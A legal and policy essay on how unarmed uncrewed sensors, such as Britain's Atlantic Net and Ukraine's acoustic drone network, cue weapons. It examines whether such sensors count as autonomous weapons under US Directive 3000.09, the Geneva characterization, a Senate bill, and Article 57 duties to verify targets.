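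The company will own and run the equipment under naval oversight, an arrangement that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025) calls anti-submarine warfare "as a service". An employee of a private company may therefore see a possible submarine on a screen before any naval officer hears of it. Scott's *UK set to decide Atlantic Net mission partner* places the service in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, which Russian submarines pass through to reach the Atlantic.

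The same think tank expects the sensors to free crewed warships for other missions. That is a sensible use of expensive ships, but a frigate on another mission takes longer to arrive and then has more ocean to search. Freeing the warships therefore depends on the sensors tracking the contact for longer or an aircraft being available to take over.

The plans for Atlantic Bastion as a whole go beyond early warning. The Royal Navy's launch statement describes ships, submarines, aircraft and uncrewed vessels joined in a "digital targeting web", a network of weapon systems that lets commanders make and carry out targeting decisions faster. The statement doesn't specify which step would become faster. Relaying cues more quickly would let the people involved check as much as before, but skipping an analyst who used to listen to the recording would make coupling tighter, even though the cueing platforms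 would still have no weapons.

For now, the speed and reach of this web are government claims. At the launch, the Navy reported £14 million of early investment by government and industry, proposals from 26 firms, and capabilities due in the water during 2026. The Royal Navy (2026) later reported successful demonstrations by smaller companies in April. LondonLovesBusiness' *Britain races to deploy drone network as Russian submarine activity surges* reports that by November the First Sea Lord, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, had promised that Atlantic Net would be operational within months, while the minister responsible gave the date as 2027. Jenkins added that NATO and a coalition of northern European allies would receive its intelligence. A cue could then reach a navy with different rules on when to attack.

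### A missile guided by other people's bearings

The US Navy has gone furthest in experiments. In an April 2021 test off San Diego, the destroyer *John Finn* hit a target far beyond its own line of sight. The Maritime Executive reports that crewed and uncrewed vessels and aircraft picked up a radio signal from the target, measured the direction it came from and sent those bearings to the destroyer. Software combined the bearings into one picture, which the crew used to fire on the target.

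Two bearings taken from different places cross at the target. The accuracy of the position depends on the angle between them. Suppose both sensors are 60 nautical miles from the target and one bearing is off by one degree. The error moves the crossing point by about 1 nautical mile if the bearings cross at a right angle, but by about 6 if they cross at 10 degrees. Cheap uncrewed craft are useful because a navy can spread them widely enough to get good angles.

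The crew decided to launch, so people controlled the use of force in the usual sense, but they were firing at something their ship could not see, based on a signal that other platforms had detected. The War Zone's *Navy SM-6 Missile Successfully Hit A Target Barge* reports that the target was a barge with equipment to reflect radar and emit signals, perhaps to make it resemble a larger ship. Since the sensors found this barge, an enemy could tow out a similar one as a decoy, much as a recording of truck noise might have fooled Igloo White. A civilian ship that happened to transmit on a similar frequency would be a worse problem.

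The test showed that a force can combine bearings from several platforms precisely enough to guide a missile. Crewed platforms and a space system also contributed, so the test did not show that uncrewed craft could have supplied the track alone. It also did not test identification, because everyone involved knew what the target was.

### Sky Fortress

Ukraine's Sky Fortress uses far simpler equipment on a far larger scale. According to General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, two engineers began it in a garage by attaching a microphone and a mobile phone to a six-foot pole to listen for the engines of Russian attack drones (Defense One, *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones*, 2024). By July 2024 there were about 9,500 sensors at less than $500 each, or under $4.75 million in total, excluding the communications, the central computer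 and the gun crews. A note from NATO's lessons-learned centre gives the number as about 14,000 (NATO JALLC, 2026). The newer sensors are purpose-built, and an engineer on the project told UNITED24 Media that the hardware was in its third generation.

If 9,500 sensors were spread evenly over Ukraine, they would be about eight kilometres apart. Each microphone needs to follow a drone only briefly before the next one picks it up. The central computer combines the reports to work out the drone's speed and direction, as Igloo White's officers did by hand from a printout. It also has to allow for the time sound takes to travel. A microphone five kilometres from a drone picks up its sound about 15 seconds late, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers roughly 700 metres in that time.

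The computer sends the route to tablets carried by mobile machine-gun teams, who drive to a spot along it and wait. According to The War Zone's *Ukraine Using Thousands Of Networked Microphones To Track Russian Drones*, the network also gives advance warning to conventional air defences. The gun crews work on the second rung, since they still have to find the drone and decide to fire. Because they aim the guns themselves, they have a chance to notice that a target is not a drone, if they can see it well enough.

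The best-known result also comes from Hecker. Militarnyi's *US General discussed the work of the Ukrainian acoustic drone detection system* quotes his example of 84 drones entering the country. The network tracked all of them, and the mobile teams shot down 80, or 95 per cent. He added that a soldier needs six hours to learn to use the tablet. The figures are impressive, but they describe a single occasion, chosen by a general who wanted his own forces to test the system. They also don't show how many drones the crews would have hit without the network, or how often it sent them out on false alarms.

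False cues probably do less harm in Ukraine than elsewhere. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so something flying low at night with a small engine is very likely a weapon, and a false cue will usually only waste a crew's time. The risk is different for the acoustic systems in the NATO note that locate Russian artillery up to 25 kilometres away, because return fire is aimed at a place on the ground, and civilians may live nearby.

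### Europe's eastern flank

In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO fighters shot some of them down. The European Commission then proposed a shared system for detecting and stopping drones, which politicians had been calling a "drone wall". It also proposed Eastern Flank Watch, a broader programme for the eastern border. The Commission's October 2025 timetable aimed for an initial drone-defence capacity by the end of 2026 and a complete one by the end of 2027.

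Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* reports that several NATO defence ministries have started buying acoustic sensors based on Ukraine's experience. The French company Thales is developing an acoustic detection network, and the Polish company Advanced Protection Systems has resumed work on one.

Poland and the Baltic states are at peace, and light aircraft, police helicopters and hobbyists' drones use their low airspace, so the same microphone with the same software would produce more false cues there than in Ukraine. National forces and NATO's air defences still carry out the armed response, and they would have to check targets much more carefully before shooting than a gun crew outside Kyiv does.

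### Towers that alert the police

Surveillance towers also cue a force that is not supposed to attack. The Sentry, made by the American defence company Anduril, is a mast with a radar and cameras. Its software detects movement, points a camera at the source, labels it as a person, vehicle or animal, and alerts an operator. US Customs and Border Protection uses these towers along the border with Mexico. Its agents can look at the picture, which makes this cue easier to check than a line of text from a submarine-hunting sensor.

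The cue also means something different, because "Person, walking north" does not describe a target. Border Patrol agents may stop and arrest people, but they may use deadly force only against an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and a tower cannot establish that such a danger exists. The arrangement is fairly safe only because of the rules that bind whoever receives the cue, and a government can change the recipient without changing the tower. The United States has made this kind of change at sea, where it has struck suspected drug boats that its Coast Guard would previously have stopped and boarded.

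Anduril also sells the Sentry for military use with the Anvil, a small interceptor that rams other drones. The tower supplies the track, and the company says an operator approves the attack. When the tower is used with the Anvil, it is two or three rungs higher on the ladder than when it is used to send a patrol car to the border.

### Unarmed designs that gained weapons

The tower is unarmed in both roles, as are the microphones mounted on poles in Ukraine. Arming either would add little protection, since a fixed gun protects only its own surroundings. Ships and underwater craft have spare room and can carry a weapon to where it is needed, and the separation between sensor and weapon has been less stable on them.

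On the day DARPA christened Sea Hunter, officials acknowledged that later autonomous warships might carry weapons, although this vessel would not, Fortune (2016) reported. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, raised the idea of arming Sea Hunter itself one day. He promised that people would make any decision to use "offensive lethal force", according to NDTV (2016). Because he specified "offensive" force, his promise would still allow automatic self-defence, which crewed warships already have.

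The Ranger, an uncrewed ship in a separate Navy programme, fired an SM-6 missile in a 2021 test, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*. OKDIARIO adds that the missile came from a modular launcher and that Leidos does not claim Seahawk carries weapons. Martin, the RAND analyst, doubted that the Navy was ready to use Seahawk to fire missiles in 2026 but expected it to study how the vessel could usefully carry them. After the carrier group sailed, Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, said of the deployment, "Imagine having more guns out there." He may have meant the idea in general, since nobody has reported a gun on Seahawk.

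Britain is moving in the same direction. Scott reports that the Type 93, a very large underwater craft planned for a later phase of Atlantic Bastion, could carry "lethal effects" as well as sensors. UA.News' *Royal Navy develops anti-submarine warfare service* lists uncrewed missile platforms among the government's plans for the wider fleet, and OKDIARIO mentions a 12-metre British uncrewed submarine that has fired an American heavyweight torpedo. Armed craft may later join Atlantic Net even if the network itself stays unarmed.

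Arming such a vessel may not take a long refit. Littlefield called ACTUV a "truck" for all sorts of payloads, and *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* reports that the Navy will keep buying uncrewed vessels that carry their payloads in containers, some of which could hold weapons. A vessel could then carry a sonar on one voyage and missiles on the next. Another navy watching from a distance might be unable to tell which was aboard.

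## When sensor and weapon count together as an autonomous weapon

US policy on autonomous weapons covers armed platforms but not unarmed ones, so loading a container of missiles onto an uncrewed vessel changes which rules apply to it. It is less clear how the policy applies when the vessel stays unarmed but sends its detections to a separate missile launcher. One can regard the vessel and the launcher as two machines, only one of which is a weapon, or as a single weapon whose parts are miles apart.

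The U.S. government's definition of an autonomous weapon starts from the platform, while the one diplomats wrote in Geneva starts from a combination of parts. Under both, whether a sensor and a weapon count together depends mostly on whether a person picks the target.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, does not apply to "unarmed platforms", whether autonomous or semi-autonomous. It separately excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

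The previous edition of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded only "unarmed, unmanned platforms". The 2023 edition dropped "unmanned", so the exclusion now also applies to crewed sensor platforms, such as the E-2 radar aircraft. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, interprets the new wording as covering armed systems but not, for example, a surveillance drone. The 2023 edition appears to be current, since the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) still cites it for the American definition.

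The directive also describes cueing as something a weapon may do. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, the system can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, but it may find, track and identify possible targets by itself, and its functions can include "cuing potential targets to operators". The same sonar software could therefore fall under the directive on a vessel with torpedoes but not on an unarmed one.

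The label affects how a weapon is reviewed. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some autonomous weapons that work under supervision, including those that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed missile attacks.

The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which covers the weapon and the related equipment and personnel it needs to be self-sufficient. A shore battery without a radar cannot find targets on its own. If an uncrewed vessel is its only source of targets, the vessel is hard to exclude from that definition.

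Three other parts of the US Department of Defense directive fit poorly with the argument that the exclusion of unarmed platforms, being specific, overrides a general definition. Under that argument, the vessel would escape review whatever its cues set off. The directive provides for "networked defense", in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the installation it protects. It requires designers to use data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. It also requires a review when a modification turns an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one.

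If the Navy connected the vessel to the shore battery so that a cue could launch a missile, the battery would become an autonomous weapon. Unless it qualified for one of the defensive exemptions, officials would have to approve it and examine where its data came from. The vessel would not need separate approval. This reading is probably better, because otherwise a developer could avoid review of any autonomous weapon by moving its sensor to a separate vessel.

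A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms requires a new review, but retraining the software the vessel uses to recognise submarines may not trigger one. The office in charge of the battery may not regard the retraining as a change to its weapon, or even hear about it.

Some descriptions of autonomous weapons assume a single machine. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that identify a target and attack it with "an onboard weapon system". Taken literally, this excludes any arrangement in which the sensor and the weapon are on separate machines. But a passing description in a briefing is weak evidence of how officials would classify such an arrangement.

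### From "integrated" to "operate together"

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems. The chair revised a draft, known as the rolling text, as states commented on it. It opens with a definition that diplomats call a "characterization".

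During 2025 the draft described such a system as an "integrated combination" of weapons and components. Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025) reports that the chair revised this part of the text during the group's September session. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that he added the word "functionally" in December. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has the December wording, and Sari quotes the version the chair circulated in June 2026, which has the same words in a different order.

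| Date | How the draft joined weapon and components | What this implies for separate platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | "integrated combination" | Sensor and weapon must form an integrated whole, but how closely is unclear |
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | The parts can be far apart if they function as one |
| June 2026 | "combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components" | The components must be integrated, though perhaps only with each other |
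| 1 September 2026 | weapons and components that "operate together" | Working together may be enough |

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records what delegates said in machine-made transcripts, which the UN does not treat as official. The transcripts contain obvious errors, such as "laws" for LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), so a speaker's exact words may have been different.

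On the first morning, the United States objected to "functionally integrated". It wanted the text to refer to components whose integrated functions enable the system to identify, select and engage a target, because the system as a whole performs these tasks, not any one component. France supported the existing draft and understood it to mean that a system could be a single unit or a range of components, which might or might not share one physical space. On the French reading, a sonar on one vessel and a missile on another could together be an autonomous weapon.

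By the next morning, delegates were discussing a version with "operate together". The United Nations transcript shows that Israel and South Africa both welcomed it, for nearly opposite reasons. Israel had found "functionally integrated" ambiguous and potentially too broad. It did not explain the danger in that statement, but a modern armed force connects almost everything to its weapons in some way, including weather data and maps. Others preferred "can", but Israel also wanted the components to operate together "to identify, select, and engage", because "to" tied them more closely to those tasks.

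Israel saw the new phrase as a way of narrowing the text. South Africa liked the phrase because it covered functions that a system performs as part of "a broader set of systems and capabilities", and so, South Africa thought, took proper account of networks. South Africa also mentioned systems that can work with one another.

The difference would matter for a surveillance network with many users. Suppose Atlantic Net, the planned British network of underwater sensors, sent the same cues to ten warships. On nine, the crew would decide whether to fire, while the tenth would launch automatically. On South Africa's reading, the network could be part of the tenth ship's weapon. Israel could answer that the network exists to inform the whole fleet and does not operate together with that one launcher in order to attack.

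### What the chair put on record

Paragraph 25, which contains the characterization, remained open until the last day. Before the group adopted its report, the chair recorded the understandings on which it had proceeded, which are in the United Nations transcript. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. Neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. States had proposed both as tests, but the group had not adopted them.

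On this understanding, classification depends on what the vessel and the weapon can do together, so a navy could not exempt a vessel because its builders intended it for surveillance. The chair's statement did not cover how closely the vessel and weapon must be linked, so the case for treating separate platforms as one system rests on the earlier debate.

In the form that Italy read out on 31 August, the characterization excludes a system when the personnel "planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target, or specific group of targets, that the system will engage. The chair explained that the personnel must have determined the group themselves, for example by choosing a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if they name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects belong to it and attacks them.

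Norway gave these examples on 1 September. A person who picks out one enemy vehicle by its licence plate has determined a specific target. A convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out each tank. But three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a group in this sense, even if the operator has identified all three, so a weapon that searches for and attacks them would still fall within the characterization. The chair's later statement neither adopted nor rejected this last point. Bangladesh had wanted the wording "a group of specific targets" instead, so that a person would have to determine every member.

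### The delay between choosing and attacking

Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. It argued that the longer a system operates and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes, according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 31 August. This is a serious objection for cueing platforms, which often lose custody of the target at the hand-off. In the earlier example of the small boat, the risk of settling on the wrong boat rose steeply with the delay, even though the crew would have chosen a specific boat every time.

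Ireland supported Brazil's proposal that the personnel should also have to determine the moment and circumstances of the engagement. Britain preferred to mention only the circumstances, and the United States only the timing. Singapore objected that nobody can determine the weather or an enemy's movements in advance, and suggested requiring personnel to take the anticipated circumstances into account.

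China and Israel resisted making the moment of engagement a condition. China pointed out that since the First World War armies have used weapons that are activated passively, so the operator cannot know beforehand when they will go off. Requiring that knowledge would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Israel saw who determines the target as the essential question, and exactly when the weapon carries out that decision as secondary.

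The understandings that the chair recorded set no limit on the delay between a person's choice of target and the attack. An attack could therefore stay outside the characterization even if the target had moved a long way in that time. A rule could meet Ireland's concern without being very precise. It could say that the choice lapses once the attacker can no longer be reasonably sure of finding the same object. That would cover the boat, and would still leave naval mines outside the characterization if they needed to stay out for other reasons.

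All of this has limited legal force. The group adopted its report by consensus, but the report is not a treaty. The chair called the paragraph a working characterization, and Turkey stated for the record that it was descriptive and did not prejudge later understandings.

### Applying the definitions to the ladder of coupling

The table applies both definitions to the five rungs and treats the vessel and the armed asset as one system wherever the text allows.

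| Rung | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva characterization |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | The vessel is exempt, and the armed asset's own weapons determine its status | Outside, because people decide everything after the alert |
| 2. Assigned track | As for an alert | Outside, if a person chooses that track as the target |
| 3. Proposed weapon | Semi-autonomous, if the recommending software belongs to the weapon system | Outside, if a person chooses each target |
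| 4. Guidance-quality track | Semi-autonomous, if an operator selects the target | Outside, if the crew choose the target before launch |
| 5. Automatic launch | Autonomous, though the vessel on its own remains exempt | Inside, if the operators have set only a class of targets |

If a system on the third rung operates under command by negation, its weapon fires unless someone objects. The system can then attack without human intervention, so it belongs on the fifth rung even though an operator is watching. The American definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can only override.

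On the fourth rung, the classification depends largely on what the weapon does after launch. A missile that follows updates about one track until impact attacks the object the crew chose, but one that flies to an old position and searches may have several objects to choose from. The directive counts weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous only if their users rely on procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker finds nothing except the selected targets. This is easy with a fresh cue in an empty ocean but harder with an hour-old cue near a fishing fleet, where the same missile comes closer to selecting its own target.

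Capability is harder to judge. A launcher with an automatic mode is capable of attacking without human intervention even when the mode is off. Some sensors can be connected to a launcher just by changing a software setting, so a vessel that sends alerts to a watch officer today might be able to trigger a launcher tomorrow. If the possibility of such a connection were enough, nearly every sensor in a networked navy would be part of an autonomous weapon, which is roughly what Israel feared. But a navy could move a system in and out of the definition by changing the setting if only the current setting counted.

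A workable middle position would be to count the vessel and launcher as one system once someone has installed the connection that lets a cue cause a launch, even if operators normally keep it switched off. That fits the chair's emphasis on capability. Other states would find it difficult to verify, because they can see a missile launcher from outside but not a software connection.

### When the person chooses only from machine cues

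In this invented case, a watch officer's screen shows three contacts that an uncrewed vessel has labelled "hostile small boat". The cues give positions but no images, and her own ship cannot detect any of the contacts. She selects the second contact and orders a missile launch.

Formally, she has determined a specific target, so the vessel and the missile together fall outside the Geneva characterization. Israel's argument supports this conclusion because a human made the targeting judgment. Under the American directive, she also kept control over the decision to select the target.

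The objection is that she identified nothing. The directive defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target", or of a specific group of targets, for engagement. The vessel's software labeled certain contacts as hostile boats and filtered out some of the many others, and she chose from what remained on her screen. France explained that the exclusion applies when a human does the targeting instead of the system, and it is doubtful that this happened here.

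The formal reading is still probably the right one. The chair's understanding depends on who determined the target, not on how much that person knew. A test based on the quality of the person's judgment would also be hard to apply in advance, because the same equipment might count as autonomous on a busy night and not on a quiet one. But the formal reading makes the definition a poor guide to how much control a human had. The system falls outside the definition whether an officer listens to a recording, asks for a second sensor and waits for a helicopter, or presses the button as soon as the label appears.

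Small changes to the procedure can change whether the system falls under the definition. If a commander orders the ship to attack everything the vessel labels hostile, he has named a class of targets, and the system falls under the definition. If the officer approves twelve scattered boats with one click, she has arguably determined each of them, but the software assembled the list, and on Norway's reading the boats are not a specific group. A designer who wanted to keep the system outside the definition would have a good reason to require a separate click for each boat. That might improve her checking a little, or she might approve each boat faster without checking any better.

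The classification matters because the safeguards in the Geneva text apply only to systems classified as autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 recommended that states take measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This could help a commander deciding whether to activate an autonomous weapon, but it would not formally apply to the officer with three labels on her screen, although she is clearly at risk of the same bias. New Zealand argued that relevant safeguards should still apply to excluded systems, and France noted that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, covers them in any case.

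### A bill that says "or"

A US Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), would extend the rules to more of these arrangements. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It is not law.

Under the Geneva text, a system must be able to do all three of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. The bill defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention or communication. Taken literally, this would include a weapon system that only identifies targets by itself, even if its crew made every decision to fire. An uncrewed vessel that identifies targets and a crewed warship that fires on them would then together be an autonomous weapon, if they counted as one weapon system.

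The drafters probably did not intend this. The same bill lists "Cuing potential targets to human operators" and identifying potential targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so one system could meet both definitions. The bill's sentence on supervised weapons also returns to the phrase "select and engage".

The overlap has limited effect because the bill's main requirements cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use artificial intelligence to generate, prioritise or recommend targets, among other things. With some exceptions, these systems would need senior approval before development and again before fielding. The watch officer's missile and the vessel that cued it could therefore need a review that the current directive does not require.

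Several of the requirements would suit a split system well. The military would have to record target selection data and operators' actions in enough detail for later review. The system would have to give operators feedback, in real time or close to it, on the quality and sufficiency of the data it relied on. A one-line cue without a confidence figure would probably not meet that requirement. If an uncrewed platform lost communications, the weapon system it belonged to could not attack targets that no authorised person had selected.

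The bill also makes one designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much artificial intelligence contributed. This commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon system. That officer is easy to identify for a single ship, but the vessel and the missile may belong to different commands, or even different countries. The bill does not define "weapon system", so it does not settle whether an unarmed vessel is part of one.

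### Rules for the sensor alone

A vessel may need a legal review even if it is not part of an autonomous weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates in March 2026 that these reviews are a legal obligation. The obligation applies to parties to the protocol, and the United States and Turkey are not parties. For this reason, Turkey objected in Geneva to language drawn from the article.

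A sonar is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the obligation to conduct a legal review depends on whether it is a "means" of warfare or whether using it is a "method". Those terms must cover something beyond weapons, or they would be redundant. A classifier that determines which contacts a missile crew hears about strongly influences what the crew attack. But binoculars and maps influence attacks too, and few people would expect a legal review of a map. Listening to the sea also breaks no rule on targeting, so a reviewer would have little to examine.

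It makes more sense to review how the sensor and the weapon work together. Launching a missile on a cue from a distant sensor vessel, without independently observing the target, is plausibly a method of warfare in its own right. A reviewer could then examine two figures that mean little for the vessel alone: how often the classifier is wrong in the waters where the navy plans to use it, and how old a cue may be before the crew must find the target again.

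Software updates complicate this. The December 2025 draft recommended reviewing modifications that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A British warship that receives cues from Atlantic Net might pass its own review and then stay unchanged for years, while the company that runs the sensors retrains their software several times. Each update could change which sounds the sensors report to the warship as possible submarines. Britain is a party to the protocol, but Article 36 does not explicitly address updates to a sensor that someone else runs.

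The American directive requires a legal review when the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. The directive applies to the vessel, if at all, only through the vessel's connection to the weapon.

### Separate rules for decision support

Decision-support software is in much the same position as the cueing vessel. The Geneva characterization does not cover it because a person makes the final choice. The argument for separate rules is that such software can shape an attack long before the stage that the weapons rules cover. If it wrongly labels a fishing boat as hostile, a rule about who fires the weapon may apply too late to help.

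A definition of a weapon broad enough to cover every program that informs an attack would include route planners and weather forecasts, and states would be reluctant to accept reviews for all of them. Existing law already binds the people who attack, whatever software they use. These are good reasons not to treat decision support as a weapon, but they do not show that ordinary testing and record-keeping would be useless or too expensive.

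In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military artificial intelligence. It covers decision support as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding. S. 4697 instead attaches requirements to weapon systems that use artificial intelligence to recommend targets. A rule written for software that analyses data from elsewhere could miss an uncrewed vessel, because the vessel collects its own data. A rule for anything that proposes targets for attack would cover both the software and the vessel, but not weather forecasts.

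### The November conference

The expert group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. States agreed to continue for another two years (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). According to a separate Anews report, a group of experts may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations refused "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

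The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a push for binding rules that about 100 countries supported, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so even a large majority could not overrule the objectors. The Red Cross cited a higher figure, 163 states, but that was for a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, where one country cannot block a vote.

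Russia had set out its reasons in September, at the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It considered existing law fully applicable, saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria argued at the same meeting that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the outstanding issues. Britain and China supported further work under the convention, but neither called for a binding treaty at the meeting. Britain wanted a mandate with broad support, and China wanted one every party could accept.

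The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding instrument that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, which makes similar demands, called the mandate "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

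Human Rights Watch complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the expert group's report, and that the final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability is especially useful when the sensor and the weapon are separate. Without it, investigators may not be able to tell which platform supplied a false label, or which software version it was running.

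The Red Cross's proposal and the campaigners' proposal could each restrict what a navy connects to an unarmed sensor, but neither would prohibit the sensor itself. The experts have until 2028 to decide how closely a sensor and a weapon must work together to count as one system, and they may also exclude certain kinds of system altogether.

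## Who must verify the target

The law of armed conflict already requires people to verify a target before they attack it, whatever diplomats decide to call a sensor and a weapon that work together. When one force detects the target and another attacks it, each may assume that the other has verified it.

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Reporting a sonar contact is not an act of violence, so the crew ashore who run an unarmed vessel do not attack anyone by sending a cue. But Article 57 applies before any violence begins, and it binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective and that no other rule of the protocol protects it. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent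 that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The duty to verify is also part of customary law (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*), so it binds states that never joined the protocol. Customary law also matters at sea, because Article 49 limits most of these treaty rules to warfare that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. For other operations at sea, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions". A torpedo attack in mid-ocean therefore falls mainly under the customary law of naval warfare. The *Newport Manual*, an expert restatement of that law cited by Sari, includes a similar duty to verify, so the submarine example still holds, provided the two countries are at war.

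### Is sending a cue part of planning an attack?

A machine cannot owe a legal duty, but the people who set the vessel's threshold, watch its reports and pass them on might owe one. At the conference that drafted the protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that Article 57 could realistically bind only senior commanders. Most states have since taken a broader view. The British manual, which Sari quotes, extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Its test is whether the person "has any discretion in the way the attack is carried out".

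Sari writes about autonomous weapons, not unarmed vessels, but one can apply the British test to each rung of the ladder of coupling. On the first rung, an alert, the vessel's staff report "probable submarine" but neither plan an attack nor decide on one, like a lookout who reports a periscope. The same is true on the second rung, where they send a continuous track to a display. But an officer who assigns that track to an aircraft with orders to attack is planning an attack. If she also supervises the vessel, she cannot leave it to someone else to check the vessel's label.

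The third rung, where software proposes a weapon, is closer to planning. Article 57 requires planners to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. Staff who review such a proposal and send it on are therefore doing planners' work, unlike a technician who only keeps the software running.

On the fourth rung, one unit supplies a track precise enough to guide another unit's missile. The firing crew decide to launch, but if the missile depends on that track until impact, an operator at the unit supplying it may be able to shift it to another object nearby. This gives the operator some discretion over how the attack proceeds, so under the British test the operator probably shares the duty to verify the target.

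On the fifth rung the cue launches the weapon, so somebody must have made the decision to attack beforehand. At the least, the commander who switches on the automatic connection has made it. The person who set the vessel's threshold has also helped choose what the weapon will attack, provided he knew what the threshold would trigger. If he set it years earlier for a surveillance mission, he could hardly be called a planner, and the commander would have to find out what a score of 0.9 means before relying on it.

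Staff who do not plan or decide on attacks still have obligations. Article 57 begins by requiring constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which include patrols that look for targets. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack does not mention only planners, and it makes sense to apply it to anyone with the authority and practical means to stop the attack.

Suppose that ten minutes after the cue, the vessel's software receives a clearer signal and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.3. The aircrew cannot call off the attack on that basis unless someone tells them. A commentary that Sari quotes describes a continuing obligation to give high priority to the collection, evaluation and "dissemination of timely target intelligence". Dissemination would have to include withdrawing a bad cue. If a vessel can send alerts but not corrections, its navy has made the duty to cancel an attack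 harder to fulfil. Even if a correction can be sent, it may be useless once the torpedo is in the water.

### Four tasks in the submarine example

Article 57 treats verification as a single act, but Sari divides it into four tasks. The attacker must gather information about the target and assess its reliability. He must then characterise the object in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective that he may attack. Finally, he must confirm that the object he is about to strike is the one he characterised, a task Sari calls individuation.

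The duty is to verify the particular object, not just the type of object. Even if mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, someone must still verify that the object a sensor has found is a launcher and not a lorry. Sari finds the same approach in the case of Pavle Strugar, whom the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The judges did not accept as sufficient an assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military, and found none.

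The table shows how the four tasks are assigned in the submarine example, first when the aircraft finds the contact again and then when it fires based on the cue alone.

| Task | The aircraft reacquires the contact | The aircraft fires on the cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | The vessel, then the aircraft with its own sensors | The vessel |
| Assess its reliability | The aircrew, who compare the cue with their own readings | The aircrew or their commander, who have only the cue and what they know of the vessel's record |
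| Characterise the object in law | The aircrew or their commander, using both sets of data | The same people, relying on the vessel's label |
| Confirm that this is the object to be struck | The aircrew, just before they release the torpedo | The vessel's software, if it still has the track; otherwise nobody |

The legal question is fairly simple for a submarine, because an enemy warship is a military objective by its nature, whatever it is doing. The harder questions are factual ones about whether the sound came from a submarine and whose submarine it was. The vessel can help establish whether it was a submarine. Identifying whose it was may depend on headquarters' records of where friendly submarines are, which neither the vessel nor the aircraft can check by listening. A neutral navy may not have told anyone where its submarines are.

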